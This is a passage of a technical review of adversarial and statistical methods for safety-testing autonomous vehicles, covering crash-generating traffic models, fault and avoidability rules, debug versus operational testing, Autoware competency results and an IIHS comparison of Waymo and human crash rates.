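| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 821 | 657 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 500 | 448 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 473 | 598 |

The attacker made at-fault crashes 11 to 23 times as common. It also exposed crashes that the tested vehicle caused and did nothing to prevent, a kind of failure that never appeared in three million ordinary episodes. In one example, the tested vehicle drove into the car ahead when its only alternative was to let the car behind run into it. A developer can correct this flaw in its training, which penalised both crashes equally and so gave the vehicle no incentive to choose the one that would have been somebody else's fault.

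Even with ten cars on the road, the attacker caused a crash that was its target's fault in only about one episode in 850. The adversaries that Chen and colleagues trained made a learned driver crash in 90.6% of episodes. The two studies used different vehicles and roads, but causing a crash is clearly harder when the target has to break the rules.

The published count needs careful reading because the text describes the crashes in the last column as the tested vehicle's responsibility, although the fault rules blame the other car. The results also leave out crashes in which another car was at fault and made no effort to avoid them, so readers can't tell how often the attacker simply drove badly.

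The rules have weaknesses too. They use only the situation one second before the crash. An attacker could cut in sharply, finish the lane change and brake, and if the tested vehicle then hit it from behind, the tested vehicle would count as at fault. About 40% of the at-fault crashes also depend on the Chinese rule about the middle lane, so the same recordings would give a different result in a country that divides blame differently.

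When Corso and colleagues added fault to adaptive stress testing, they judged the tested car's behavior over the whole episode rather than only its last second. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS defines a minimum safe distance based on the speeds, reaction times and braking limits of the road users. It also specifies how each of them should respond when two are closer than that distance. The search counted a collision as a failure only if the tested car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the episode.

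The comparison used 1,000 episodes from an adversary trained with this rule and 1,000 from one trained without it. Without the rule, the car was blameless in the most common type of crash, such as one where the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the rule, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most crashes for more than a quarter of the time. In a typical example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

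Whether a car is judged to have behaved properly depends on the numbers in the rules. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay, so the car has to brake as soon as it is closer than the safe distance. At 15 metres per second, with the braking limit they chose, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is about 16 metres. If the rules assumed braking only half as hard, it would be about 33 metres. A car that started braking 20 metres away would therefore be behaving properly under the first limit but braking too late under the second.

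### Searching a learned traffic model

Fault rules don't make the other drivers behave like people. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a method intended to make their behavior more realistic by searching for crashes inside a model trained on recorded traffic. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that represents each vehicle's motion over the next few seconds as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. Its prior estimates how probable each vector is, given the road and the vehicles' recent movements, and its decoder turns the vectors back into paths.

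STRIVE starts from an eight-second recorded scene. It keeps the first two seconds and adjusts the latent vectors of all the other vehicles to change the remaining six, so as to minimise

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

- L_adv is small when another vehicle comes close to the tested vehicle.
- L_prior is large when the movements are improbable under the traffic model.
- L_init grows as the scene moves away from the original recording.
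- L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting one another or leaving the road.

The method needs gradients, which a black-box planner can't supply. It therefore uses a surrogate for the tested vehicle inside the traffic model and keeps adjusting the surrogate to match the planner's actual path. For the rule-based planner tested, the surrogate ended up an average of 1.23 metres from that path, less than a third of a car's length.

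Rempe and colleagues found that a strong realism penalty made it difficult to cause any crash, because the recordings contained none. They therefore gave each vehicle its own weight in L_prior:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ)

Here N is the number of other vehicles, zᵢ is the latent vector of vehicle i, and γᵢ falls towards zero as vehicle i becomes the most likely to hit the tested vehicle. L_init uses the same weights. The realism terms therefore keep uninvolved vehicles close to recorded traffic but hardly restrain the car that causes the crash. The decoder still limits that car to movements a vehicle can make, which meets the physical requirement better than the human one.

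For each crash, STRIVE then holds the other vehicles to their adversarial paths and searches for a path that the tested vehicle could have taken to avoid a collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. This removes cases such as several cars squeezing the tested vehicle from all sides.

The researchers started with 1,200 sequences from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving, and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful crash. The rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of the new crashes. Against a car that replayed its recorded path, STRIVE caused crashes in 43.7% of scenes and found a way to avoid 82.4% of those crashes.

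STRIVE's adversary accelerated about half as hard as one that controlled a single car's acceleration and steering without a traffic model (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²), and more of its crashes were avoidable (83.5% against 73.4%). Its behavior was also much more probable under the traffic model, but that comparison is circular because STRIVE used the same model to generate its scenes.

### Avoidable by whom?

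A driver may be unable to avoid a crash that a computer with full knowledge of the next six seconds could avoid. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the "careful and competent" driver described in the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which sets out how quickly and how hard that driver would brake. Xiao and colleagues replay each generated crash with the other car's path unchanged and a model of this driver controlling the tested vehicle's speed. If the careful driver avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the tested vehicle.

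"Responsibility" here means that a careful driver could have avoided the crash, regardless of who was legally at fault. If another driver runs a red light and a careful driver in the tested vehicle's place would have braked in time, the crash counts against the tested vehicle.

Their generator, CARS, starts from a model of recorded driving and fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning to approach the tested vehicle and hit it. At every step it reassesses which surrounding car poses the greatest threat, and the attacker changes in 12% to 16% of episodes. The table gives the percentage of crashes that three models of a careful driver would have avoided. The last column gives the average share of time the attacker exceeded limits on acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, or sideways acceleration.

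| Generator and traffic | UN fuzzy safety model | Japanese model | RSS | Time outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, nuScenes | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 36.4 |
| SafeSim, nuScenes | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 |
| CARS, nuScenes | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 0.04 |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 | 0.00 |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 | 2.3 |

STRIVE's figure of 7.3% is far below the 82% to 87% that Rempe and colleagues reported. The two studies tested different planners, but the difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap. STRIVE's search for a way out can steer and is given the other cars' future movements. The careful driver can only brake, along the path the tested vehicle actually took, and only after a delay. STRIVE's most common crash was head-on, which braking does little to prevent if the other car keeps coming.

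All three careful-driver models would have avoided 73.8% of the CARS crashes on nuScenes, and none would have avoided 2.2%. Whether the other 24% were preventable depends on the model. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also found that the estimated share of preventable crashes depends strongly on the chosen driver model. It describes a more lenient standard, which compares the vehicle with a careful driver across a category of scenarios. A vehicle could then meet the standard despite failing in some cases that the careful driver handles, as long as it did better in others.

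Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their careful driver is least suitable for roundabouts and other conflicts that involve sideways movement. The replay also holds the attacker's path fixed, although the attacker learned to close in on the tested vehicle and might have adjusted if its target had braked, so some crashes may look easier to avoid than they were. The attacker's published reward has no term for attribution. It rewards getting close to the tested vehicle and hitting it, and the careful driver is used only afterwards. The high percentages must therefore come from how the attacker approaches, and they could change with a different tested vehicle or road.

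*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates scenarios with large language models, uses simple geometry to decide whether a crash was avoidable. It labels a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the tested vehicle had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more than v²/13 + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the required distance ahead is about 19 metres. The formula allows no reaction time, and half a second would add 7.5 metres at that speed. In one set-up, 39.8% of crashes were avoidable when the simulator's built-in autopilot drove the tested car, and 84.1% when a learned driver did. The percentage depends on the tested vehicle as well as the adversary, so it can't be used as a fixed score for a method of generating crashes.

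### Staying close to recorded traffic

To make the adversary humanlike, most recent methods compare it with a model of recorded traffic. Hao and colleagues reward it for actions that resemble human driving, using the imitation-learning method that O'Kelly and colleagues used to build their traffic model. *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (Dyro, Foutter and colleagues, 2024) alters a predicted path to cause a collision and defines realism by how well the alteration fits the data behind the prediction model.

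*Evaluation as Evolution* makes the comparison explicit with a KL penalty. Its traffic model is a diffusion model, which generates paths by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The adversary adds a push at each step. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

E[c(x)] + λ · KL(P_adv ‖ P0)

where P_adv is the distribution of adversarial traffic, c(x) is a cost that is low for episodes ending in a crash, and λ sets the price of departing from the traffic model. The size of the pushes gives the KL divergence directly, so the method can penalise it without computing the probability of a whole episode.

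A standard result gives the best solution to this problem:

P_adv(x) ∝ P0(x) · exp(−c(x)/λ)

Suppose the cost function assigns 0 to a crash and 1 to any other episode, and one episode in a million ends in a crash under the traffic model P0. With λ at 0.1, crashes become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to other episodes, and make up roughly 2% of the adversarial traffic. With λ at 0.05, nearly every episode is a crash. In both cases, a crash that is ten times as likely as another under P0 is still ten times as likely in the adversarial traffic. As λ approaches zero, the adversary's distribution approaches that of the perfect importance sampler.

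The method only approximates this solution. It selects a few vehicles whose movements could change the outcome, and a language model rejects unsuitable ones, such as parked cars. An attack term guides the selected vehicles, while a feasibility term keeps all vehicles within physical limits and traffic rules. Partway through, the method mixes in a rough plan of the intended crash, which the KL formula doesn't account for. The table shows the effect of each part on a rule-based tested car.

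| Terms in use | Tested car crashes | Realism score | A vehicle leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility only | 3.6% | 0.765 | 0.19% |
| Attack only | 87.9% | 0.729 | 1.44% |
| Both | 51.4% | 0.746 | 0.10% |
| Both, with the rough plan | 57.1% | 0.785 | 0.31% |

The realism score compares speeds and other motion statistics with real ones, and higher is better. In the main comparison on nuScenes, the method caused failures in 60.3% of cases with a score of 0.743, while STRIVE caused failures in 51.3% with a score of 0.612. A vehicle left the road in 0.14% of the method's cases and 3.31% of STRIVE's. None of these measures covers whether the tested car could have avoided the crash.

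Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate the two requirements in *SaFeR*. Their traffic model chooses among 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate for each car at each step. The adversary may use only the n most probable combinations, which they call a trust region. From that region it picks the combination that brings it closest to the tested vehicle, unless a second neural network predicts that the tested vehicle would then have no way to escape. The researchers trained this second network on 300,000 simulated interactions.

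| Size of trust region (n) | Collision rate | Solution rate | Difference from real speeds | Difference from real accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Increasing the trust region from 10 actions to 20 nearly quadruples the collision rate and hardly changes the measured realism. A further increase to 50 adds few collisions and makes the speeds much less realistic, so Cui and colleagues chose 20. When they removed the escape network and kept the trust region at 20, the solution rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, but the two measures of realism barely changed. Humanlike traffic can therefore produce a large share of crashes that the tested vehicle can't avoid, so a tester has to check both that the traffic is realistic and that the crashes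 are avoidable.

Cui and colleagues measured the 76.1% collision rate against a car that replayed its recorded path and couldn't react. They measured the solution rate by letting one planner drive instead, and that planner had also helped produce the training data for the escape network. A competent planner avoids most of these crashes, so the collision rate is not a failure rate for any driving software.

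Limiting each action is also weaker than limiting the whole episode. If an adversary repeatedly picks an action one tenth as likely as the most likely one, each choice looks ordinary, but after ten steps its path is ten billion times less likely than the path formed by the most likely actions. A KL penalty adds up over the episode, so it would penalize this.

### What a realism constraint leaves out

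*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring tension in which a purely adversarial objective can produce unrealistic behaviour, while a strict realism constraint may make the adversary less effective. The collision rate of 20.3% in the smallest trust region is an example of the second problem. The constraint also limits which kinds of failure the search can find.

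If the traffic model gives wrong-way driving a probability of zero, P_adv also gives it zero for any value of λ, and a trust region excludes it for the same reason. If the model makes extreme manoeuvres too rare, as models based on a bell curve do, the penalty will steer the adversary away from manoeuvres that real drivers make. The stricter the constraint, the more the search misses behaviour that is missing from the data, and the closer it comes to sampling from P0.

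Those gaps can be large. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of recording. Each scene shows many vehicles, but that is still very little driving from which to learn how people behave just before a crash, and none of the scenes contains a crash. STRIVE's low weight for the attacking car was sensible because it let the search depart from the data where the data were least informative, but it also left little to make that car behave like a human driver.

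Rules about physics and fault depend much less on recorded traffic. A car's braking distance doesn't depend on whether a dataset includes emergency stops, and traffic law covers wrong-way drivers even if the dataset has none. An avoidability test needs some human data to set the careful driver's reaction time, but it doesn't require data on how often each danger occurs. However, these rules don't separate plausible mistakes from bizarre ones, so an adversary that drives lawfully and always leaves the tested car a way to avoid a crash may still do things no person would do.

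Testers can also keep adversaries humanlike by basing them on a theory of human error. The 2023 study that described the hostile driver also trained a driver that underestimated the probability of a collision, as a person might. Its crashes came mainly from mistakes that the study classed as reasonable. Such an adversary can make a familiar kind of mistake in a situation that no dataset contains. However, this approach depends on the theory being right, and the tester has to decide how far the adversary may underestimate the probability of a collision.

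A developer who wants both kinds of evidence could run the search several times with different values of λ. Failures that appear under a strict constraint are probably close to ordinary traffic. Those that appear only under a loose constraint need separate evidence, such as crash reports, that someone would drive that way.

### How generated crashes compare with real ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared generated crashes with reconstructions of real crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. They divided each crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency and colliding.

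In real crashes, drivers usually brake harder as the collision approaches. The adversaries produced by STRIVE and a newer method, LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating towards the tested vehicle, with little emergency response. This is direct evidence for the objection to adversarial testing, even for methods that use a learned traffic model. A driver who brakes at the last moment also gives the tested vehicle more time to escape than one who speeds up.

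Peng and colleagues built CrashSim to correct this. For each recorded scene, a model that interprets images and text picks a car that might cause a crash. The program finds a similar real crash in a database, and a diffusion model generates new traffic that follows the timing and relative movements of that crash. The emergency response took up 32% of the process in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when CrashSim ran without the database.

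The total variation distance between CrashSim's mix of crash types and the mix in American crash statistics was 0.093, so about 9% of CrashSim's crashes would have to change type for the two to match. Without the image-and-text model, the distance was 0.281. Lane-change crashes remained too common because nuScenes contains many cars in neighbouring lanes.

CrashSim agrees with real crashes partly because Peng and colleagues guided the generator with the same kinds of crash records that they used to judge it. A comparison with crashes kept out of the database would be more convincing. They also generated the scenarios around the tested car's recorded path and then kept them fixed. When a new planner takes a different path, the attacking car does not adjust to it, so some crashes may disappear or change for reasons unrelated to the planner's skill.

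Most crashes in these records involved only human drivers, and autonomous vehicles may crash in different ways. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 970 reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes in California. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous vehicle were the largest group, at 27.4%. Side-on conflicts at intersections made up 18.6%, and lane changes and merges 16.1%.

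Many adversarial methods would discard the most common of these crashes, in which another driver hits the autonomous vehicle from behind. The fault rules of Zhang and colleagues blame the car behind. In STRIVE, the tested vehicle was least likely to have a way to avoid crashes from behind, which Rempe and colleagues attribute to careless following drivers. But the tested vehicle may have contributed by stopping unexpectedly. Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light, and a driver who hit it from behind would probably have been blamed. A developer who looks only at crashes where the tested vehicle was at fault could miss that defect. The California reports can't show how often this happens, because they give too little detail about how the vehicles interacted. Alam and colleagues scored the reports 0.97 for describing the general situation and 0.48 for describing the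 details of that interaction.

### Is a rare failure worth repairing?

Even if adversarial crashes are rare, an avoidable crash is arguably a defect that developers should fix, however seldom it would happen. This argument is strong when the fix has no side effects, as with extending a car's sensing beyond the kerb.

Other repairs make ordinary driving worse, as Rempe and colleagues found when they tuned their rule-based planner on STRIVE's crashes. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision, counting only scenes not used for tuning.

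| Planner | Ordinary scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6 | 68.6 |
| Tuned on both kinds | 6.0 | 51.4 |
| With a separate mode for dangerous scenes | 4.6 | 54.3 |

Tuning one set of parameters on both adversarial and ordinary scenes prevented many crashes in the adversarial scenes but increased crashes in the ordinary ones. At these crash rates, the retuned planner would crash less often overall only if more than about 7.5% of its driving were as dangerous as STRIVE's scenes. Real traffic is far less dangerous than that, so this repair would probably have made the vehicle less safe. Its crashes also happened at higher speeds, averaging 13.9 metres per second in adversarial scenes, up from 10.5.

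The separate mode avoided the problem. A small learned component processed the last two seconds of traffic and switched to a second set of parameters when a crash seemed likely. The planner kept most of the improvement in adversarial scenes, and its collision rate in ordinary ones stayed at 4.6%. A developer can justify such a repair even if the dangerous scenes are very rare, but only after also testing it in ordinary traffic.

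The adversarial scenes also exposed the planner's inability to change lanes, which tuning couldn't fix. As a result, most head-on crashes and crashes from behind happened under every setting the researchers tried. Rempe and colleagues already knew about this limitation, so finding it helps confirm that the search can detect real flaws. A car should be able to leave its lane to avoid a crash, even if drivers rarely behave like STRIVE's adversaries.

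## What can a decision to release a vehicle rest on?

Suppose a developer has repaired every failure that adversarial traffic exposed, and a new search finds none. The vehicle may now be safe, but the search could also have found nothing because the adversary was too weak to expose the remaining failures, the developer stopped the search too soon, or the tester excluded the one action that would have caused a crash.

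### When the search finds nothing

In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini link the trust a tester can gain from a clean result to the chance that the tests would have revealed a fault.

Suppose a tester believes there is a 50% chance that a vehicle has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the search would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 47%.

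Testers seldom know how likely their search is to find a weakness. They can estimate this roughly by running the search on a vehicle with a known flaw, as Koren and colleagues did with the car that ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb. But a search that finds one flaw may still miss another that is harder to find.

How often a car fails in adversarial tests depends heavily on how the adversary was trained. Wachi's full method made the same car fail about 14 times as often as the basic version did. The failure rate also depends on which actions the adversary can take. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number of actions their adversary could choose from, its collision rate nearly quadrupled. The search budget matters most when failures are rare. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid robot fell so rarely that a short random search would probably have found no falls.

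For the same reasons, adversarial crash percentages from different papers can't be compared. Chen and colleagues trained adversaries that each controlled three cars and were rewarded for any crash. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained one that controlled a single car and was rewarded only if the tested vehicle was to blame, so its much lower success rate doesn't show that the vehicle it tested was safer.

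A fairer comparison would follow Behzadan and Munir's advice to use the same training method and settings for every vehicle. Even then, it would rank the vehicles only by how well they resist that kind of adversary.

When a test produces no crashes, importance weights have nothing to weight, and adversarial traffic can give a looser limit on the overall crash probability than the same number of episodes of ordinary traffic. Suppose each episode has one critical moment, at which the tester chooses between ordinary and adversarial behaviour with equal probability, so that no weight can exceed two. If 10,000 episodes pass without a crash, the crash probability in the adversarial traffic is below about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. In ordinary traffic it could be up to twice as high, or about 6 in 10,000. Ten thousand crash-free episodes of ordinary traffic would have given a limit of about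 3 in 10,000. The adversarial test gives a much tighter limit only for the dangers that it made more common.

### More kinds of failure, fewer crashes

A search that does find failures can also mislead someone choosing between vehicles. Suppose an adversary finds every weakness in two vehicles. Vehicle A has one, reacting late when cars join a motorway from a slip road. Vehicle B has twenty, each involving something unusual, such as a mattress in the road.

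| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 1 | 20 |
| Crashes per million miles from each kind | 2 | 0.02 |
| Total crashes per million miles | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total after the developer repairs up to ten kinds | 0 | 0.2 |

Vehicle B has twenty times as many kinds of failure as vehicle A but one fifth of the crashes. If both companies had to release their vehicles as they are, B would be the better choice. If each company had time to repair ten kinds of failure, A would become the safer vehicle, provided that the repairs worked and A had no other weaknesses. The number of kinds of failure is useful for planning repairs, but it doesn't show which vehicle will crash less often.

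### An older dispute in software testing

In the 1990s, software engineers were already arguing over whether to look for failures or to test under expected use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first approach debug testing and the second operational testing. Debug testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, while operational testers draw inputs with the same probabilities as in real use and wait for failures to appear.

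Developers who followed the Cleanroom method generally did no debug testing. They argued that operational testing would find failures in proportion to their importance and also estimate reliability. The idea of giving up debug testing deeply disturbed experienced developers of software such as flight controls, and one critic wrote that Cleanroom led to false confidence.

Earlier studies had compared the two approaches by their chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead asked which approach leaves the program more reliable once developers have fixed everything it found. In their model, a program has several failure regions, each of which is a set of inputs that a single fix removes. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the probability that an input in ordinary use falls in the region, and a detection rate dᵢ, the probability that a debug test does. After T tests and the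 resulting fixes, the expected probability of failure in use is

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T for debug testing, and

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T for operational testing.

Each term is the region's failure rate multiplied by the chance that all T tests missed it. For a vehicle, qᵢ would be the probability that a weakness causes a crash in ordinary traffic, and dᵢ the probability that it causes one in adversarial traffic.

With only one region, debug testing produces the more reliable program whenever d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test require different amounts of resources and both probabilities are small, debug testing is better when d times the number of debug tests the tester can run is greater than q times the number of operational tests the tester can run with the same resources. Suppose a weakness causes a crash once in a million ordinary episodes and once in a thousand adversarial ones. The adversarial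 search is better even if each of its episodes requires a hundred times the resources.

When there are several regions, debug testing is still better if it has the higher detection rate for each one. Otherwise it may keep finding failures that rarely happen in use and miss the one that matters. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because the testing seems to succeed but barely improves the program.

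In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs. One large failure region covers 1% of inputs, and five small ones cover 0.1% each. To reduce the failure rate to 1% or less, developers have to fix either the large region or all five small ones. Each approach gets six tests. The debug tester aims one test at each region, and the test aimed at the large region has only a 1% chance of finding it.

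| Approach | Chance of finding each small region with the test aimed at it | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | Not aimed | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing | 70% | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing | 50% | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug testing | 100% for four, 1% for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

A debug test with a 50% chance of finding a small region is 500 times as likely to find it as an operational test. Debug testing still reaches the target less often in that case, because it usually misses the large region and at least one of the five small ones.

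Even the most favourable case barely meets the target. Frankl and colleagues list its average remaining failure rate as 0.1%, but their assumptions give 0.99%, because the large region survives 99% of the time.

The better approach can also depend on how long testing lasts. In another of their examples, a program has one large failure region and 19 smaller ones, and debug testing is good at finding the large region but almost never finds the others. After 400 tests, the average failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. The two are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the rate is 0.07% with operational testing and 0.19% with debug testing. An adversary that repeats its first successful attack has the same problem, since running it for longer exposes no new weaknesses.

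Both approaches have difficulty with vehicles that rarely crash. Operational testing seldom produces a failure for developers to fix, so Frankl and colleagues think only debug testing offers some hope of further improvement. But debug testing can't show how reliable the vehicle has become, because the failure rate in testing need not be related to the rate in use. Importance sampling partly overcomes this problem, although its result is only as accurate as the traffic model.

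Frankl and colleagues' model assumes that every fix works perfectly and causes no new failures, which they accept is unrealistic. Fixes often fall short of this. The car that Kulkarni and colleagues retrained became vulnerable to old attacks again, and one of Rempe and colleagues' repairs increased collisions in ordinary scenes. The model also ranks failures only by how often they happen, so a failure that scrapes a bumper ranks as high as an equally frequent one that kills someone.

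Frankl and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may suit different stages of a project. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, later took up the idea of using both. A vehicle developer could search for failures while the software is still changing, then freeze the software and measure the vehicle's crash rate in ordinary traffic.

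### From passed cases to a confidence level

Liu and colleagues' Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test more closely than their Driving Intelligence Test does. It checks skills such as responding to a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. Liu and colleagues say a test of basic skills is necessary because vehicles also fail during routine driving. They cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

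The tester usually describes each scenario by two numbers. For a cut-in, these are the distance between the two cars and their relative speed when the other car starts to cut in. Liu and colleagues took the realistic range of these numbers from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each combination by how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. They left out trivial and impossible combinations and chose more test cases from the riskier ones that remained. The vehicle attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

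To turn passed cases into a confidence level, Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases too. Each passed case therefore covers a neighbourhood around it with a radius of 1/δ, where δ is the risk of the case. An easy case covers a large neighbourhood and a hard case a small one. The confidence after n passed cases is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(c) q(c) dc

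where p(c) is the probability that the vehicle would fail case c, given the cases it has passed, and q(c) gives more weight to easier cases. The integral runs over all the neighbourhoods. The tester adds cases until the confidence exceeds a chosen target.

Nobody knows p(c). In their cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1, which makes p(c) zero throughout every neighbourhood. The printed formula covers only those neighbourhoods, so it gives 100% confidence after a single passed case. Part II of the study mentions a 95% confidence level for choosing the cases, which may refer to how much of the scenario the neighbourhoods cover. Either way, the test results don't show that the neighbourhoods contain no hidden failures, because the example assumes it.

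Ordinary statistics would support a much weaker conclusion from the cut-in test's 36 cases. If the cases were independent random draws, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the vehicle fails fewer than about 8% of such cases.

### Does passing one case mean passing the next?

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 skills in simulation. It passed six and failed eight.

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
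|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Respond to a stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a car turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
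| Join a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Respond to a car joining a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a car turning left | 99 | 55.6% |
| Respond to an oncoming car entering the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% |

Across all 783 cases, 511 of the 2,349 runs (about 22%) ended in a collision. This percentage depends on how many cases Liu and colleagues chose for each skill, so it is not a crash rate.

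The detailed results can be used to check the assumption about neighbouring cases. When Autoware turned left across traffic, five cases led to a collision in at least one of three runs, but none did in all three. Passing a case once therefore did not guarantee passing it again.

Small differences in the initial time-to-collision mattered when another car turned right in front of Autoware. In the first run of one case, the time-to-collision began at 1.25 seconds, and Autoware hit the other car without braking. In the two repeats, it began at 1.26 and 1.28 seconds, and Autoware braked and avoided the collision. Autoware didn't brake in any of its six collisions in this scenario, although braking could have prevented them.

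The size of the neighbourhoods is also questionable, because Autoware often failed cases that Liu and colleagues had graded as low-risk. It collided in 39 of 96 low-risk runs with a car turning left, and in 21 of 27 with a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In all six runs of two low-risk roundabout cases, it pulled ahead of a joining car and then braked, and the other car hit it from behind. The grades reflect how much braking a case requires, not how difficult it is for Autoware, so a large neighbourhood around a low-risk case can contain failures.

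In defence of the method, Autoware failed these skills, so Liu and colleagues would not have certified them. Repeating each case three times also helped to catch intermittent failures. However, only three of the 72 cases with a car turning right led to a collision. A tester who drew 36 (the number used for cut-ins) of those cases at random would have had about a 12% chance of missing all three and certifying the skill.

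A run without a collision isn't always evidence of skill, either. Autoware never steered away from the oncoming car in any of its 153 runs. Of the 44 runs without a collision, 24 ended before the cars met, and in the other 20 the oncoming car left enough room to pass. Liu and colleagues examine safety margins as well as collisions. For example, Autoware passed the test in which a car drifts over from the next lane, but they classed its driving as aggressive in about half of the runs.

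Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on a track, using a dummy car that turned left and a dummy child that crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each skill. This is encouraging because Autoware had failed both skills in simulation, but five passes per skill cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 45%. They present the track test only as a demonstration that outsiders can run it on a commercial vehicle.

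### Evidence from the road

The strongest public evidence about a released vehicle is the July 2026 study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo crashes reported to the federal government with police records of crashes by human drivers. A direct comparison would have been unfair to Waymo, because companies have to report many minor incidents that a person would not report to the police.

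According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off, and incidents that didn't involve a real crash, which left 736 crashes. They then read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene.

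They judged about 22% of the crashes to be reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them with no human driver. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles, while people had driven 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's resulting crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, as IIHS reports.

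Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* questions the result because the human sample is so much larger and the researchers kept less than a quarter of the autonomous-vehicle crashes. The difference in sample size is not a serious problem, because Waymo would have had about 200 crashes at the human rate, and chance can't explain a drop to 64. The researchers had to leave out minor crashes to make the comparison fair. They may have misjudged some crash descriptions, but they would need to have wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes to account for the whole difference.

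A stronger objection from Jalopnik is that Waymo drove in big cities at lower speeds and stayed off highways. The human mileage is regional, so the two groups probably drove on a different mix of roads. The study's summary doesn't show how much this affected the result.

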